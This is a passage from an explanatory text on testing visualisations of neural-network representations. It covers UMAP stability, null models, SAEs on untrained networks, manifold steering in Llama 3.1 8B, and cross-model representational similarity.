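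Van der Hoorn and colleagues also use the labels to choose the perplexity. For the brain fibres, the suggested value was 606, compared with a common default of 30. Using labels this way is helpful when the groups are already known to exist. For a map of concepts it risks circular reasoning, because a researcher who tunes the map until animals and tools separate can't then use the separation as evidence that the model distinguishes them. The scores also don't measure the distances between groups, because the graph contains no information about them.

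### Repeating the picture

The next test is to make the picture again and see whether it stays the same. Nylund and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, with the same default settings and different random seeds. To compare two layouts, they shifted, rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference, called the Procrustes distance. Without this alignment, a map that had only turned upside down would count as different.

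Stability varied widely between datasets. For points on circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using the same data and settings could have reported different numbers of clusters.

A more worrying result is that layouts can agree with each other and still mislead. For random points from a three-dimensional bell curve, the median of 1,000 layouts was almost identical to a single layout, yet the layouts showed dense and sparse areas that came only from noise in the sample. An analyst who checked several seeds would have found the same areas each time and might have concluded that they were real.

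An accidental clump in the sample can reappear in every run because rerunning the map with a new seed tests only the layout. The vectors don't change, so the links between neighbours stay nearly the same. Nylund and colleagues therefore also change the data before each run, either by adding a little random noise or by mapping a random subset of the points. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns and hardly affected measures of map quality. Larger changes generally preserved large-scale structure better but close neighbours worse.

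Nylund and colleagues then combine the layouts into an ensemble by taking each point's median position. If a point lands on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half, the mean would put it in the middle, where no run had placed it. The median can also give a position that appears in no run if the program takes the median of each coordinate separately, although Nylund and colleagues write that it always gives a position from at least one. For example, the positions (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a median of (1, 1).

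A median map still hides how much the points moved. One alternative is to surround each dot with an ellipse covering most of its positions across the runs. On a concept map, a large ellipse around "bat" would show that its current neighbours are unreliable. Nylund and colleagues compare this display with four others but do not determine which helps readers most.

In another case that Nylund and colleagues describe, a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States published a UMAP map coloured by the race that people had reported. The colours formed what looked like clearly separate clusters, and critics objected that the map falsely implied that race is biologically determined. Nylund and colleagues attribute the sharp clusters to UMAP. Running UMAP again might not have revealed the problem, since it could exaggerate the same gaps every time.

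Researchers checking a feature map should repeat the process from SAE training onward, because a second training run can produce a substantially different list of features. They should likewise repeat maps of activations with new prompts, because a loop of weekdays that appears with only one sentence template may be a property of the template.

### Data without the structure

A repeatable shape may still be meaningless, so we also need to check how often the same method produces it from data without the structure. This is usually done with a null model, which keeps some properties of the data and removes the one in question. As we saw earlier, random vectors produce the same polytopes as real concepts. For regions of features that fire together, shuffled clusters serve as the baseline.

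Shuffling labels is the simplest null model. *De novo identification of universal cell mechanics gene signatures* uses it to find out how often randomly labelled samples would be separated on an axis at least as well as the real groups. If we make K shuffles and m of them separate the groups at least as well as the real labels, the estimated probability is

p = (1 + m) / (1 + K)

Small pictures often fail this test because a few points can separate into groups by chance. Suppose a plot has three mammals on the left and three other animals on the right. There are 20 ways to label three of the six points "mammal", and two of them separate the groups perfectly, with the mammals either all on the left or all on the right. Random labels would therefore produce perfect separation 10% of the time. With five animals in each group, the chance is 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

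The shuffled data must go through every step of the original analysis. If researchers looked at 320 plots and published the clearest one, they should also make 320 plots from each shuffle and keep the clearest. If they used LDA to fit the projection to the labels, they should fit a new projection for each shuffle. Otherwise the real data have an advantage that has nothing to do with the model.

Another null model replaces the vectors with random ones that have the same mean μ and the same covariance matrix C. A program can generate them with

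x = μ + Lz, where LLᵀ = C

and z is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve. These vectors have the same dominant directions as the real ones, so PCA gives about the same shares of variance. They don't have clusters, loops or a meaningful order, and any that appear in their picture come from chance or from the drawing method.

We can test a circle of weekdays by comparing it with seven random points that have the same covariance. If the circle has a radius of 1, each random point has a 22% chance of falling within 0.5 of the centre. All seven points avoid that area about 17% of the time, so an empty centre isn't strong evidence of a circle. Finding the days in the correct order is much stronger evidence, because random points have only a 1 in 360 chance of falling in that order.

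### Features from an untrained network

Another null model replaces the whole network with one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of randomised versions. One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight table. Another kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. A third used the models' published weights from before training.

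A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features from every sparse autoencoder. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the label alone, whether the marks showed where the feature fired. The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred scored near chance.

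The control helps explain the result. In the randomised networks, the word "dog" always enters as the same vector, even if that vector is random. The untrained layers change the vector but don't erase the difference between "dog" and other words. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "dog", and the label "the word dog" will predict very well when that feature fires.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many tokens a feature responds to. They measured it with the entropy

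H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on only one token scores 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as we would expect if features there respond to ideas that many words can express. In the randomised models it stayed low. This is only an indirect measure of abstraction, since a feature that fires on eight unrelated tokens also scores 3.

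Other results show a clearer advantage for trained models. Bricken and colleagues had found that similar scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because individual words are already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful idea in chess needn't correspond to anything rare in the input.

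This matters for feature maps, especially those that place features by their labels. Suppose an untrained network has features for the tokens "dog", "cat" and "horse". Their labels would all mention animals, so a text-embedding model would probably place them close together. The map would then have an animal region, although the network had learned nothing about animals. If the token vectors were also random, a map of the features' directions would group these three only by chance.

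Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested how much the SAE itself needs to learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but kept parts of them at or near their random starting values. In a "frozen" version, the feature directions didn't change at all. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. With BatchTopK, a type of SAE, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for how well labels predicted its features, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary version. The two also scored about the same in a test of changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

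Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Their results support this, but the soft-frozen directions aren't entirely random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, which allows substantial learning because random directions in Gemma are almost perpendicular. The fully frozen version did noticeably worse on some tests, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, compared with about 0.73 for the ordinary SAE.

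Even so, a soft-frozen SAE would be a poor basis for a map of directions. If two of its features had moved as far as possible towards the same learned direction, their cosine would be only about 0.36, because their random parts would still point different ways. The features could have accurate labels and useful effects even if their positions on the map were mostly random. So good scores for individual features aren't evidence that the distances between them mean anything.

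Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of which occurred much more often than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common. If SAEs trained on real models behave the same way, rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a feature map.

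### Steering along a curve

The tests so far compare a picture with vectors or with random data. To find out whether the model uses a shape, researchers must change activations along that shape and observe the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at layer 28.

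For each day of the week, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all questions with that answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a smooth curve through them in the order of the days. They then fitted a second curve to the model's answers, treating each answer as a list of probabilities, one for each day. When the correct answer is Friday, the model gives "Friday" most of the probability and gives Thursday and Saturday some of the rest, so the answers form a loop too.

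To steer a model from Tuesday to Friday, researchers replaced its activation with points along a path between the average activations for those two days. One path was a straight line, and the other followed the curve formed by the days. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the middle of the straight line would be 0.22 from the centre. It would be 0.81 from Wednesday and Thursday and 1.22 from Sunday, so it isn't very close to any day. The middle of the curved path would be 0.45 from Wednesday and Thursday and 2 from Sunday.

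The answers changed in line with this geometry. Along the curve, probability moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-consecutive days, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any of the days.

To measure how unnatural the answers were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each one with the closest point q on the curve of normal answers. For an answer with probabilities p, the distance is

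−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two lists are identical. They added up this distance along each path. The table gives the totals, together with the correlation between two kinds of distance in activation space and distance along the curve of answers.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Unnaturalness, curved path | Unnaturalness, straight path |
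|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path was 2.8 times as unnatural. The correlations are weaker evidence, despite looking more impressive, because both curves pass through the concepts in the same known order. Suppose we replaced the averages for the letters with random vectors in a high-dimensional space and joined them alphabetically. Each step would be about equally long, so the distance along the path from "C" to "Q" would still be nearly proportional to the number of letters between them. If the steps on the curve of answers were also fairly even, the correlation would be close to 1 even though the path through activation space had no meaningful shape.

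Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, choosing a path along the curve of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The fitted curve matched the activations they found better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the curve explained 77% of the variation and the straight line 42%. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%, so the curve left about half of the variation unexplained.

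The method also worked on surfaces. In the task where a prompt arranges familiar words on an invented grid, the researchers fitted a surface to the activations and could steer the model's position horizontally without changing it vertically. In a small video model of a car in a valley, curved steering moved the car smoothly up the hill, while straight steering produced blurred or ambiguous pictures. These pictures are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between distances in activations and in "behaviour", because the model's own decoder produced them. The researchers calculated the "behaviour", a probability for each position, from the same activations.

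These experiments are evidence that the geometry affects the model's answers, since changing only the path changed them. They don't confirm every feature of the plots. The curve runs through 64 dimensions and the plots show three, so a visible bend or gap may not have affected the answers. The researchers also supplied the order of the concepts when they fitted the curve, so they tested that order but didn't discover it.

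It is also unclear whether the smooth curve between the days matters. Inserting the average activation for "Wednesday" should make the model answer "Wednesday", whatever shape the averages form. A chain of short straight lines from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday would pass through the same averages and might work just as well. The comparison with one long straight line shows that a path needs to stay near normal activations, but not whether a smooth curve works better than such a chain.

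Layer 28 is also near the end of the 32-layer model, so the experiment shows more about how the model expresses an answer than about how it calculates one. Wurgaft and colleagues list steering intermediate steps as future work, along with more abstract concepts such as refusal and persuasion, for which nobody knows the right order in advance.

### Comparing different models

If two separately trained models arrange concepts in the same way, the arrangement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The Quanta Magazine article with the cat made of lines was about this similarity between models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models become more alike as they improve because they approach the same statistical model of reality. They expected this even of models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

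Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each of n inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, we list the k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

If the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are "dog", "animal" and "fish" in one model and "dog", "animal" and "lion" in the other, "cat" contributes ⅔ to the score because two of the three neighbours match. The score compares only the lists, so the models can have different numbers of dimensions, but it doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are.

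Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much of the reported agreement could arise by chance. They proved that two unrelated models, compared using k neighbours and n inputs, have an average score of k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for the usual 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Chance agreement is a much larger problem for measures that compare all the similarities at once. When a model has many more dimensions than there are inputs, nearly all the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so nearly every entry in its table of similarities is about the same. Two unrelated models of this kind therefore have similar tables. Larger models have more dimensions, so they can look more alike without having learned anything in common. Brbić says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the project began with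 the question of why two random, untrained models should have any similarity at all.

Depth can also bias the comparison, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 chances for an accidental match, while two with 30 layers each have 900.

To correct both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, repeated the search for the best pair of layers, and recorded its score. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

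(observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With CKA, a common measure that compares whole tables of similarities, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no agreement after correction. They conclude that as models improve, they become more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

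On this evidence, two models may well both put "cat" near "dog" but differ in how much closer "cat" is to "dog" than to "fish". So a drawing that joins neighbours with lines is more likely to hold across models than a map whose distances matter.

Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the number of inputs tested. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the score for vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets of inputs if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays fixed, but remains stable if k grows in proportion to the set. Ten neighbours are 1% of 1,000 inputs but only 0.001% of a million, so a fixed k tests for much more specific similarities in the larger set. The models may therefore both place a photograph of a cat near other animals but differ in which animal pictures they place closest to it.

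Agreement between models also doesn't show that they have found the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations, and that a stronger case would have to examine how models use their representations in tasks. Shared training data could also explain it. Large language models learn from much of the same public text, and the statistics of that text alone are enough to arrange the months in a circle, so two models could both show the circle because they learned from similar text.

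Vision models and language models seem to share less, but they aren't completely separate. The comparison included CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, and classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose categories come from WordNet. The captions and categories already indicated, in people's words, which pictures belong together. Models such as DINOv2 learned without captions or category labels, so their agreement with language models is more informative. But people chose which photographs to take and publish, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things.
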